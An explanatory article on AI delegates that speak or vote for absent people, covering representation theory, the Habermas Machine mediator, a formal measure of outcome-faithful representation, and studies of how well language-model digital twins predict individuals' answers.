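# AI delegates that speak for absent people and interests in deliberation and negotiation

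## What does it mean for an AI to speak for someone who is absent?

An AI delegate is a software agent that speaks, votes or bargains for a party who is not present. Most current delegates run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The absent party, called the principal, is usually one person, sometimes a group, and in some proposals a river or a generation not yet born. Researchers have suggested delegates for legislatures, citizens' assemblies, shareholder votes and office meetings, and in the past two years they have started to build them and test them with real people.

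Suppose the committee of a block of flats meets one afternoon to decide whether to accept the landlord's proposed rent increase. One tenant is at work, but she has set up an agent, which interviewed her the week before about how much more she could pay and what she thinks of the state of the building. The agent reads the committee's messages as they arrive and posts replies in her name, arguing against the full increase and mentioning the broken lift. Then a neighbour suggests accepting the increase in return for a new roof. The agent replies to this too, although the interview never covered the roof. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys use a similar rent decision as an example of the choices people usually hear about only after someone else has made them.

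### Where the agent's words come from

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of how well models imitate people's cultural tastes, compares it to a search engine's autocomplete, though far larger and more sophisticated. The text a user or developer gives the model is called the prompt, and the model's output continues from it. If the prompt describes someone ("a nurse of 41 who rents a two-room flat and worries about money"), that description is called a persona, and the model will write roughly as such a person might. An agent is a model plus ordinary software that lets it read incoming messages, keep notes and take actions such as posting or voting. Developers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on examples of what a particular person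 or group has written or chosen.

The tenant's agent can draw on its notes from the interview and on whatever its training makes likely. Its notes cover the rent but not the roof, so on the roof it falls back on the model prior, which is what people in general, or people who resemble her on paper, tend to write about roofs. The prior may happen to match her view. But the sentence about the roof reads as fluently as the one about the rent, so the committee cannot tell from the wording which of the two came from her.

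### Mediator, simulation, delegate

The same model could play quite different roles in that meeting. As a mediator, it would help the tenants who were present find a shared position, but it would not represent any of them. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 participants. Each participant writes an opinion. One model drafts candidate group statements, another predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements people see. The participants then rank and criticise those statements, and the system revises them. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

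A mediator of this kind already contains something like a delegate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes its core as a simulated election that uses predicted votes instead of real ones, and reports that this part contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The machine remains a mediator because the people whose votes it predicts are present and can reject the result.

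Simulation drops that safeguard because it has a different purpose. To estimate how a population might answer a survey, a researcher can write a few hundred personas, ask a model the questions once for each, and count the answers. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) calls this practice silicon sampling and the simulated units synthetic respondents. The count can be right even when the individual answers are wrong, a gap that gives *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) its title. Suppose that 60 of 100 tenants oppose the rent increase and 40 accept it. A simulation that assigns 60 noes and 40 yeses at random gets the total right but misstates, on average, the positions of 48 tenants. Those errors may not matter much to a pollster, but they matter a good deal to a tenant whose vote is misstated.

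A delegate's output counts as the contribution of a particular person, its principal. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as representing an absent individual's preferences through a proxy. The paper distinguishes this from most earlier work on simulating people because the proxy must be faithful to the individual and hold up in interaction with others. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a report on a public platform for such agents, places delegation between mediation and simulation. Mediation can only work with people who have time to take part. Simulation can reach everybody, but the people it simulates cannot see or correct the output. A delegate, on this account, acts while its principal is away and then lets the principal inspect and change what it said.

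### Making present what is absent

Political theorists have long debated what it means to stand in for others, mostly with members of parliament in mind. They usually start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), whose simplest definition of "represent" is to "make present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* entry calls this definition straightforward but inadequate, since it leaves open how a representative gets the position and what a good one would do. Pitkin's further distinctions address those questions, and they apply to software better than one might expect.

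Authorisation is how a representative comes to hold the role. Voters authorise a legislator by electing them, and the tenant authorised her agent by switching it on. Accountability means that the people represented can later demand an explanation or impose a penalty. According to the encyclopedia, neither idea contains any standard of good conduct. An agent that was properly authorised and can be removed may still get everything wrong about the roof. An agent may also be accurate without being authorised. A digital twin, which is a model supplied with data about one real person in order to predict that person's choices, might forecast every vote the tenant would cast without her ever having heard of it. Low and Duys, who favour delegation, concede that being able to predict a person's vote does not give an agent that person's permission to cast it.

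Accountability also changes somewhat when the representative is a program. The encyclopedia follows the political scientist Jane Mansbridge in separating two senses of the word: punishing a representative and requiring it to give an account of itself. The tenant can delete her agent, but the agent has no seat or reputation to lose, so the threat of deletion influences it far less than the threat of defeat influences politicians. Giving an account matters more here, and it requires at least a record of what the agent posted and which of her statements it relied on.

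Pitkin also separated standing for someone from acting for someone. A representative stands for people by resembling them or by serving as a symbol they accept, and acts for them by doing things on their behalf and in their interest. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* sharpens the contrast with the German verbs *vertreten* (to act for someone) and *darstellen* (to portray). It adds that a portrayal always shows its subject *as* something, which Pitkin's wording obscures. A persona prompt, for example, may portray the tenant as a nurse on a tight budget or as a ten-year resident who wants the building kept up. Both are true of her, but they would lead an agent to give quite different replies about the roof. An accurate portrayal therefore doesn't guarantee good advocacy, and someone has to choose which portrayal to use.

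Acting for an absent person raises an old dispute about whether a representative should do as its constituents would do or follow its own judgement of what is best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies this dispute to AI. An "AI delegate", as the term is used here, could follow either standard.

### Who is absent, and who could object

How far anyone can check a delegate depends on why its principal is absent. The tenant is only at work, so she can read the exchange that evening and say that the reply about the roof was wrong. Her correction still counts if the committee has not yet voted. A researcher can run the same check in advance by asking her to write her own answer and comparing it with the agent's. But she has to review what the agent said, and in Low and Duys's experience, getting people to come back and do this was at least as hard as representing them in the first place.

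Now suppose the block also houses subtenants, who have no seat on the committee, and somebody has a model speak as "a subtenant", though no subtenant appointed it. Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, describes a similar system for public policy. Agents with the personas of different stakeholders debate a proposal, and the software reports who would be affected, the reasoning behind each position and where the agents failed to agree. This kind of portrayal can be checked, but less strictly. Someone could ask a sample of subtenants whether they recognise themselves in it, but they will probably disagree with one another, and one subtenant's objection does not show that the portrayal is wrong about the rest. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, makes the same point about digital twins of political parties. A personal twin can be compared with what its person says,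 while a collective one has to bring many viewpoints together without losing the differences among them. The model may instead flatten the group or turn it into a caricature, a known risk that *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* raises about simulated survey samples.

Whether such an agent represents the subtenants depends on the theory of representation. If representation requires authorisation, the agent does not represent them. But unelected groups such as charities and lobbyists often speak for people, and some theorists have widened the concept to include them. On Andrew Rehfeld's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. The committee's acceptance would then be enough, whatever the subtenants thought, so calling the agent a representative guarantees little by itself. Saward's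 *The representative claim* treats claim-making as central to representation and criticises the influence of Pitkin's assumptions on the subject. That view seems more useful for personas of this sort. When the agent says "as a subtenant, I ...", it claims to speak for others. The subtenants can challenge that claim, so it matters in practice whether they ever hear of it.

Some parties, such as the people who will live in the block in 2090 and the swifts that nest under its roof, have an interest in the roof but can never be asked about it, so the agent's answers can't be compared with theirs. We can still check the facts the agent relies on (such as whether swifts need the gaps in the eaves), the steps of its argument, and the choices of whoever wrote its instructions. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a less ambitious approach. John Dryzek and Simon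 Niemeyer proposed representing discourses, meaning shared sets of concepts and assumptions, when not everyone affected by a decision can take part. An agent could then speak for a conservationist outlook, and conservationists could say whether it did so properly. That would test how faithfully the agent represents their view of swifts, but not how well it speaks for the swifts themselves.

### Arguing and bargaining

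The rent meeting involves both deliberation and negotiation, which require different things of a delegate. When the tenants discuss whether the landlord's costs have really gone up, they are deliberating. They offer reasons, and any of them might change their mind. They are negotiating when they offer him three per cent in exchange for a two-year lease, because each side wants good terms and can walk away. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces the ideal of deliberation to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted the "unforced force of the better argument" to prevail over coercion and bargaining power.

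Candour can help a deliberation but weaken a negotiating position. If the tenant could afford the whole increase, saying so would help her neighbours judge how much the building's tenants can pay, but it would also reveal her limit to the landlord. A change of position in a negotiation is a concession, and she can decide in advance how far the agent may go. In a deliberation, changing positions may be the purpose of the discussion, but the agent has heard the arguments and she has not, so nobody knows whether they would have persuaded her.

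Agents also seem to disagree little unless their interests conflict. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents speaking for simulated people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest round the design allowed, because the agents already agreed. When the researchers then had agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, the outcomes varied more. Easy agreement on written rules is therefore poor evidence that the people the agents speak for want the same thing.

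### From e-democracy to language-model agents

The idea is older than language models. According to Gudiño-Rosero, the psychologist and computer scientist Joseph Licklider suggested in the 1960s that people and computers working together could make better decisions than either alone. Software proxies for citizens came later. *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy* (Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi, 2005) proposed using mobile agents, programs that can move from one computer to another, to support activities such as attending conventions and voting for a candidate. The aim was largely to make such applications easier to develop. A 2007 proposal was called "deliberationware". According to Anthis and colleagues, the technology of the time was too limited for any major test of these schemes.

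The version that caught on dates from 11 January 2018, when César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, suggested in a conversation in Santiago de Chile that every citizen be given a digital twin. In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo argues that direct democracy is limited by citizens' attention, since the means of communication already exist. When Madrid let residents vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros, only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. A twin would read each bill and predict how its owner would vote. Gudiño-Rosero adds that parties bundle many proposals together partly to spare voters the effort of judging each one, so if software did that work, a citizen could back one candidate's tax plan and another's health plan.

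Hidalgo did not think the technology was ready. He compared his smart speaker and household robot unfavourably with his coffee machine, and he wanted unofficial, non-binding experiments. From the start, his design let people choose their prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, switch whenever they liked, and correct their digital twin when it guessed wrong. This contradicts Low and Duys's claim that every version of the digital twin leaves people no further say over how it represents them, though the claim may be fair for many later simulations.

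Language models made the proposal testable. By 2024, Gudiño-Rosero, Hidalgo and a colleague were fine-tuning them on the policy choices of Brazilian volunteers. In 2025, Jarrett and colleagues trained them to stand in for members of small discussion groups, and in 2026 agents began to deliberate for users of a public website. Proponents still disagree about how much to hand over to agents. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes a return to direct democracy in which every citizen has an agent that votes on each piece of legislation. Hidalgo says the idea was never to offload democracy onto "a senate of digital twins". After testing their agents with 746 people, Anthis and colleagues recommend using them to amplify human input and warn against using them to replace it.

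## What would count as faithful representation?

When the tenant gets home from work, she could judge her agent by whether it wrote what she would have written, or by whether the committee's decision is as good for her as it would have been if she had attended. An agent can pass only one of these tests. It might phrase everything in its own way and still get her the same rent, or it might copy her style perfectly but get one figure wrong and cost her a good deal of money.

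According to *From Delegates to Trustees*, evaluations of AI representatives typically treat people's stated preferences, such as survey responses, as the truth and check how closely the model matches them. In February 2025, Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed comparing decisions instead. They consider a delegate faithful if the group's decision is worth as much to the principal as it would have been had the principal taken part. They call this representational equivalence, though outcome equivalence is a plainer name.

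### From equal words to equal payoffs

In this account, participants numbered 1 to n have to settle on one outcome, ω, such as a rent increase or an agreed text. Each participant has a behaviour, π, which gives the probability of each thing they might say in a given situation, x. The situation includes everything said so far. A decision mechanism, τ, takes the situation and the latest contributions and produces the next situation. The mechanism could be a chair who sums up after each round, a voting rule or an AI mediator. The process stops after a fixed number of steps, and the final situation is the outcome. A payoff function then assigns each participant a number for how good the outcome is for them, given their preferences.

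Let π now stand for the group's behaviour when everyone speaks for themselves, and π′ for its behaviour when a delegate speaks for one or more of them. The strictest comparison requires π′ to give every possible contribution the same probability as π in every situation. A delegate that met this standard would be a clone. It would have to be as likely as the tenant to use each of the ways she might phrase a point, but it wouldn't have to produce her exact sentence on a particular day.

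Jarrett and colleagues train their agents to imitate people's words, but they argue that imitation is both too strong and too weak as a test of representation. It is too strong because much of what people write makes no difference to the result. If the tenant opens with "Hi all" and her agent with "Dear neighbours", the agent has failed to imitate her, but the rent will be the same. Ideally one would split each message into a part that affects the result and a part that doesn't, rather like content and style, and compare only the first. They concede that such a split is seldom available.

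The test is too weak because small errors can grow in the course of a discussion. Suppose the agent writes that she could accept "up to 5 per cent" where she would have written "up to 3 per cent". The wording is almost identical, but the chair drafts a proposal around the 5, the neighbours respond to the draft, and in the next round the agent is commenting on a proposal that would not have existed if she had been there. The paper also proves that a perfect clone passes the looser tests, so this objection applies only to imperfect copies. Real delegates are imperfect, though, and a score for similar wording doesn't measure the effect of their remaining errors.

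A looser requirement is identical transitions. It looks at one step of the process at a time. Take any rule Q that assigns a score to a situation and to what people say in it. If the participants have said u in situation x, the mechanism produces a new situation x′ and they respond with u′. The expected score after that step is:

E over x′ from τ(x, u), then E over u′ from π(x′), of Q(x′, u′)

Here E means the average, weighted by probability. (In reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, this one-step averaging is called a Bellman operator.) The delegate passes if the average is the same under π′ as under π, from every starting point and for every mechanism and scoring rule under consideration. If any mechanism and any scoring rule are allowed, only a clone can pass, because a scoring rule could give a point for "Hi all" and the delegate would then fail if its greeting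 differed. The paper's proof uses a similar rule.

The paper requires identical expected payoffs, meaning that each participant can expect the same payoff from the whole discussion with the delegate as without it. The calculation applies the same averaging backwards, step by step, from the payoffs at the end of the process to the beginning. A greeting that affects nobody's payoff therefore no longer matters to the comparison. Every clone meets this requirement, but so do other delegates whenever some part of what people say has no bearing on the payoffs.

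No real delegate will match the payoffs exactly, so Jarrett and colleagues also define a measure of how far it misses:

Representativity(π, π′) = max over τ and Q of L( E(Q(ω)) under π and τ, E(Q(ω)) under π′ and τ )

Q now scores final outcomes, with one number for each participant. For a given mechanism and way of valuing outcomes, the measure compares the scores participants can expect when everyone speaks for themselves with those they can expect when the delegate is in place. L is the distance between these two lists of numbers. The final score is the largest distance across all the mechanisms and valuations under consideration. Despite the measure's name, lower scores are better, and a perfect representative scores zero.

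### Three tenants and a rent increase

Suppose three tenants, Ana, Ben and Carla, have to decide what rent increase to offer their landlord. Ana wants 3 per cent, Ben wants 4, and Carla wants 8 because she is keen to keep the landlord happy. Each person's payoff is 10 minus the distance, in percentage points, between the decision and the figure that person wants. Ana is at work, and her delegate misreads its notes and proposes no increase. The tenants might choose the middle figure of the three or the average.

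| Rule | Who speaks for Ana | Proposals | Decision | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | Carla's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle figure | Ana | 3, 4, 8 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle figure | Delegate | 0, 4, 8 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | Ana | 3, 4, 8 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | Delegate | 0, 4, 8 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

If the tenants take the middle figure, the delegate passes perfectly even though it was off by three percentage points. If they take the average, every payoff changes by 1. If L is the average size of these changes, the delegate's score over both rules is 1, the worse of its two results. Ana gains from the error, but the measure still counts it as a departure. That seems right, because the delegate pushed for something Ana never wanted and left Carla worse off.

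Under the middle-figure rule, only some mistakes leave the decision unchanged. If the delegate had proposed 9 per cent, the decision would have risen to 8 and Ana's payoff would have dropped from 9 to 5. Averaging has a different weakness, because errors can cancel out. Suppose delegates replace both Ana and Ben and propose 1 and 6 instead of 3 and 4. The average is still 5, so nobody's payoff changes, but neither delegate has stated its principal's view. Taking the middle figure would reveal these errors, since the decision would move from 4 to 6.

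*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed language-model agents in a network and had them choose repeatedly whether to cooperate. As a group, the agents reproduced the human pattern of cooperation, but individually they did not match people. As with simulated surveys, a correct group result is weak evidence that any one person's delegate is faithful.

The choice of mechanism also matters in real votes. *Generative AI voting* (2024) used records of City Idea, a vote on local projects, to study what happens when AI stands in for voters who are likely to abstain. When AI represented more than half of these abstainers, the result came considerably closer to the one full participation would have produced. The improvement was larger under the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend, than under a rule that funds the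 most popular projects first. When the agents stood in for people who resembled active voters, they made almost no difference.

So it makes little sense to call a delegate faithful without naming the decision and the procedure. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) takes a similar position on survey research. It treats whether digital twins can replace human respondents as an empirical question, to be tested separately for each quantity a researcher wants to estimate, and warns that realistic behaviour is not enough.

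### The mediator in the experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tried out their account on the Habermas Machine because they needed a mechanism that real people had used. How much their experiment can show therefore depends partly on the machine's results.

The machine uses two fine-tuned copies of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, one to draft group statements and one to predict how people will rank them. In the 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues, participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant privately wrote an opinion of up to 200 words and later a critique of the winning statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the machine's predictions as a matrix with a score for every pair of person and statement. The machine infers these scores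 rather than collecting them from people. A voting rule then combines the resulting rankings in a way that keeps very similar statements from splitting the vote.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus if the group liked their statements best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. This lead over amateurs is modest, and the machine's speed is probably a stronger argument in its favor. It wrote statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

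Jarrett and colleagues later gave delegates the job of writing critiques, so it matters what the critiques contribute. In a separate test, 245 people wrote critiques and then compared revised statements from two versions of the machine, one that had seen the critiques and one that had not. They preferred the statements that drew on the critiques, so the critiques carry information the machine can use. The critiques also seem to help dissenters. People on the minority side made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

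Participants' own positions also shifted. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among another 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

In their 2026 reassessment, Tessler and colleagues are more cautious. They doubt that any model will ever predict people's preferences perfectly, and they worry that the errors will fall unevenly, for example on people who write in non-standard English. One remedy they suggest is to let participants see and correct the predictions about them. They also point out that the machine's design assumes that participants are sincere, so someone who learns how it works might exaggerate to shift the statement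 toward their own view. The published tests used groups of no more than five. With a thousand people, a system built to win endorsement might produce a short, bland statement, so they suggest finding agreement within small virtual groups first and then among the groups.

### Liking a statement and reasoning together

Some critics think that the machine's success has little to do with deliberation. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), notes that participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and always alone. Nobody has to answer another person's argument. The article also objects to naming the machine after Habermas. It argues that, for him, a discussion works only if people are open to agreement, but they may well finish without agreeing, and that he calls consensus itself "unattainable". The machine, by contrast, fails if it doesn't produce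 a statement that people accept. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions the nature of the agreement the machine generates. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as an exercise of people's autonomy.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes the objection more precise. A high ranking could mean that participants took in each other's reasons and reached common ground, or that the model found wording nobody minded much. Because the rankings look the same in both cases, Flechtner calls the result underdetermined, though not wrong. A measure from political science, the Deliberative Reason Index, might distinguish the two cases. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. The index is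 high when, across pairs of participants, the level of agreement on the considerations matches the level of agreement on the policies, so a group can score well while still disagreeing about what to do.

The 2024 results answer part of this. Reading other people's opinions did not bring groups closer together, so the mediated process must have added something, though perhaps nothing specific to the AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, and they suggest that private mediation itself could be responsible. Palomo Hernández also overstates how closely the design is tied to agreement, because a group statement can describe both what people agree on and where they still differ. But the developers trained the machine to win endorsement, and Flechtner seems right that endorsement can't show whether people reasoned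 together.

The dispute matters for delegates because Jarrett and colleagues measure how well a participant does by how much they agree with the final statement. If agreement is an incomplete measure of a good deliberation, a delegate could secure a statement the participant agrees with just as much as one they had helped to write, and yet may not have represented them well. Ana might like her delegate's statement as much as her own, but she won't have heard Ben's case for a new roof.

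The formal account also treats Ana's preferences as fixed, but taking part may change them. In the 2024 study, participants reported in 30% of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's. If Ana's view would have moved too, her payoff depends on whether we use the preferences she has now or the ones she would have had after taking part, and the formal definition gives no way to choose between them.

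### Delegating one step

Low and colleagues observe that mediation still requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Jarrett and colleagues delegated only the last of these tasks. In their experiment, people wrote their own opinions on a question, and the agent critiqued the machine's draft for them.

The data came from the Habermas Machine study and covered 2,290 participants in 1,662 episodes, each of which was one group's discussion of one question. The researchers trained their agents on 1,332 episodes and tested them on the other 330, with no person or question appearing in both sets. The agents were versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both are small by today's standards, so the results don't show the limits of current models. For each size, the team compared the original model with one fine-tuned on people's real critiques.

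Each agent received the question, the participant's opinion on it and the draft statement. When the researchers added other information, the participant's opinions and critiques on other questions helped most. Demographic details such as age, region and voting history helped much less on their own, and adding them to the participant's writings hardly helped further.

In one of the paper's examples, a participant supported some mandatory wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model's response agreed with the draft and added that the tax should not be so severe that people leave, which is close to the participant's view. The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model's response only approved of the draft and praised its nuance. Without fine-tuning, the 30-billion-parameter model's response questioned whether there should be such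 a tax at all, although the participant supported one.

To see how much such differences mattered, the researchers replaced either one participant's critique or the whole group's with critiques from the agents, then compared the mediator's resulting statement with the one based on people's own critiques. A separate model estimated how strongly each represented participant would agree with each statement. The untuned models caused a significant loss of estimated agreement in both cases. The fine-tuned models caused little or no loss, which is the paper's main evidence that training agents for this role is feasible.

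The team also had a much larger language model, PaLM 2, compare the statements directly. When an agent replaced one critique, all four versions did about equally well, and even the worst, the untuned 1-billion model, came within 13% of the best possible score. When agents replaced the whole group, that model's gap widened to 30%, and the fine-tuned 30-billion model did notably better than the rest. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tends to disregard outlier critiques, and they think this explains the narrow gap when only one critique was replaced. If so, a poor delegate could pass this comparison for the same reason that Ana's delegate could propose 0 per cent without changing the middle figure. The estimated payoffs were more sensitive and did distinguish the untuned models from the fine-tuned ones.

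Tessler and colleagues' measurements show that the same mediator gives minority opinions extra weight after the critiques. This seems at odds with the finding about outliers, but the two may be compatible. A minority in those measurements is everyone on the less popular side of a question, whereas an outlier may be a single critique that resembles none of the others. If the mediator was going to ignore the objection of a person with unusual views, a delegate that leaves it out does her no measurable harm. The delegate will then count as faithful under outcome equivalence, which compares how she fared with how she would have fared speaking for herself in the same process, however badly that process treats her.

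The formal measure partly protects against insensitive mechanisms because it takes the worst result over a range of them. The experiment used one mediator and averaged over its episodes, so a delegate that did well in it might do badly with a chair who pays close attention to lone objections. Nobody has run that comparison on these agents.

The estimates of agreement are a more serious weakness. No participant judged whether the statements that resulted from the agents' critiques were acceptable. The payoffs came from another 1-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, developed in the same line of research as the mediator, so the model that scored the outcomes may well share some blind spots with the models that produced them. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest basis for any claim about representation and call for tests with people. Their principals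 were also only partly absent, because each had already written an opinion on the question under discussion, as if Ana had sent the committee a letter about the roof and missed only the second round.

The paper proposes the agents for use in simulation, not as substitutes for human accountability in decisions. An organisation that wants to improve a mediator could test changes on simulated participants before inviting real ones, but the paper requires the final evaluation to involve humans. The experiment was possible because an agent's critique could be compared with one from the person it represented. A deployed delegate would have no such critique for comparison, so whoever relies on it has to judge beforehand how well it can predict what that person would have said.

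## How well can a model predict what an absent person would say?

Researchers test this by putting the same questions to a person and to a model that has some information about that person, then counting how often the answers agree. *From Delegates to Trustees* calls what these tests measure "behavioral cloning." More than three thousand people have taken part in such tests. The tests don't involve a group or a decision, so they can't establish outcome equivalence, but they are much easier to run than tests that could.

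### Brazilian voters and the party line

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website called Brazucracia were shown pairs of policy proposals and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 of these choices, made by 267 people, to fine-tune six language models. They trained each model on half of the participants and had it predict the other half's choices from short descriptions of those participants, including details such as age, sex, education and political leaning.

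The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, and three others predicted about 70%. Random guessing would get 50%. The researchers also compared the models with a harder baseline, the "bundle rule", which predicts that people on the left always pick Lula's proposals and people on the right always pick Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The three exceptions all concerned left-leaning people who chose a proposal from Bolsonaro's programme (some proposals appeared in both programmes). When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that party loyalty could not predict the choice, the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time.

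The models in this study are now old and small, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. The study also tested something narrower than a personal delegate. The model had no record of the person's earlier choices, so it was predicting what someone of that description would choose. Nobody knows the highest score a model could have achieved, either. Gudiño-Rosero, whose thesis reprints the study, puts the reliability of the whole group's ranking of proposals at about 95%, but that figure doesn't measure how often an individual would make the same choice twice.

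### Scoring an agent against the person's own consistency

People often change their answers when they take a survey again. Suppose the tenant answers 100 questions, answers them again two weeks later, and repeats 80 of her original answers. Her agent matches 68 of the originals. Its normalised accuracy is 68 divided by 80, or 0.85. A score of 1 would mean the agent matched her original answers as often as she did.

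Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported almost exactly these figures. They recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer. The interviewer improvised follow-up questions around a script that sociologists had written for another project, covering people's life stories and their views on current issues. Participants then completed surveys, games and experiments, and repeated them all two weeks later. The researchers created an agent for each participant by giving a language model the full transcript of that person's interview and having it answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents matched 68.85% of people's answers. Participants matched 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later, and dividing the first figure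 by the second gives 0.85. Agents that had only demographic details scored 0.71 on the same measure.

Agents with a normalised accuracy of 0.85 still got nearly a third of the answers wrong. In late 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and added a baseline that gives everybody the most common answer to each question. This baseline matched 59.3% of answers, while participants repeated 79.5% of their own, so an agent can reach a normalised accuracy of about 0.75 without any information about the person it represents.

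The table uses the revised figures. Its normalised scores divide one average by the other. The last column shows how far each method moves from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer towards people's consistency with their own answers.

| Information given to the model | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
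| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Both, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

On this evidence, a persona built from age, race, sex and politics is barely better than no persona. An interview or a survey gets the agent about halfway. Jarrett and colleagues' much smaller models also gained more from a participant's own writing than from demographic details.

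### Interviews, surveys and fine-tuning

In 2024, Park and colleagues concluded that interviews were a better source than surveys for predicting people's answers. Their revised paper doesn't support that conclusion, probably because the test changed. In the original comparison, the researchers withheld from the survey-based agents every question in the same category as the one they had to predict. In the revision, they withheld only the General Social Survey questions they were asking, and the survey-based agents did about as well as the interview-based ones. A survey seems to help most when it includes a question close to the new one. Interviews were still better for predicting people's background, work and religion, and surveys for predicting their attitudes, which may be why combining them worked better than using either alone.

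A delegate may not need a two-hour interview. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it by less than a point, so how people speak seems to matter much less than the facts they mention. The model found some answers in the interview and inferred others. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for instance, probably has no supervisor at work. The researchers estimate that an interview states the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives grounds for inferring about four more. For roughly half the questions, then, the agent has to answer without relevant evidence from the interview.

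Fine-tuning a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, produced the best score in the table. But the researchers trained it on participants' own answers to the study's questions, and no such answers exist for a proposal that someone has only just made.

Richer information about participants did not improve the agents' predictions of choices about money. Participants played five games for real payments, deciding, for example, how much to give a stranger or contribute to a common pot. None of the prompted agents came closer to people's choices than a guess of the average choice would have. Agents given interviews or surveys tracked the differences between people less well than agents given only demographics, though the drop was not statistically significant for agents given only interviews. On average, the agents chose too much like someone who cares only about earnings. Park and colleagues suggest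 that people's accounts of their values may not reveal how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a good interview would do little to prepare a delegate to bargain over rent.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

The largest test of whether personal data helps used a public dataset called Twin-2K-500. More than 2,000 Americans had answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions, which took almost two and a half hours on average. In initial testing, digital twins built from these answers scored 72% on questions the researchers had held back, which was 88% of the score for people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Nobody had yet compared the twins with simpler personas.

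In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with those of their digital twins. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of misinformation, and gave each twin the same questions as its human counterpart. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so the scores can't be compared with Park's. If a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83.

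The full twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person averaged 0.746, and one given no personal information averaged 0.734. Random answers averaged 0.629. Hundreds of extra answers per person therefore raised the average by only 0.002 over demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

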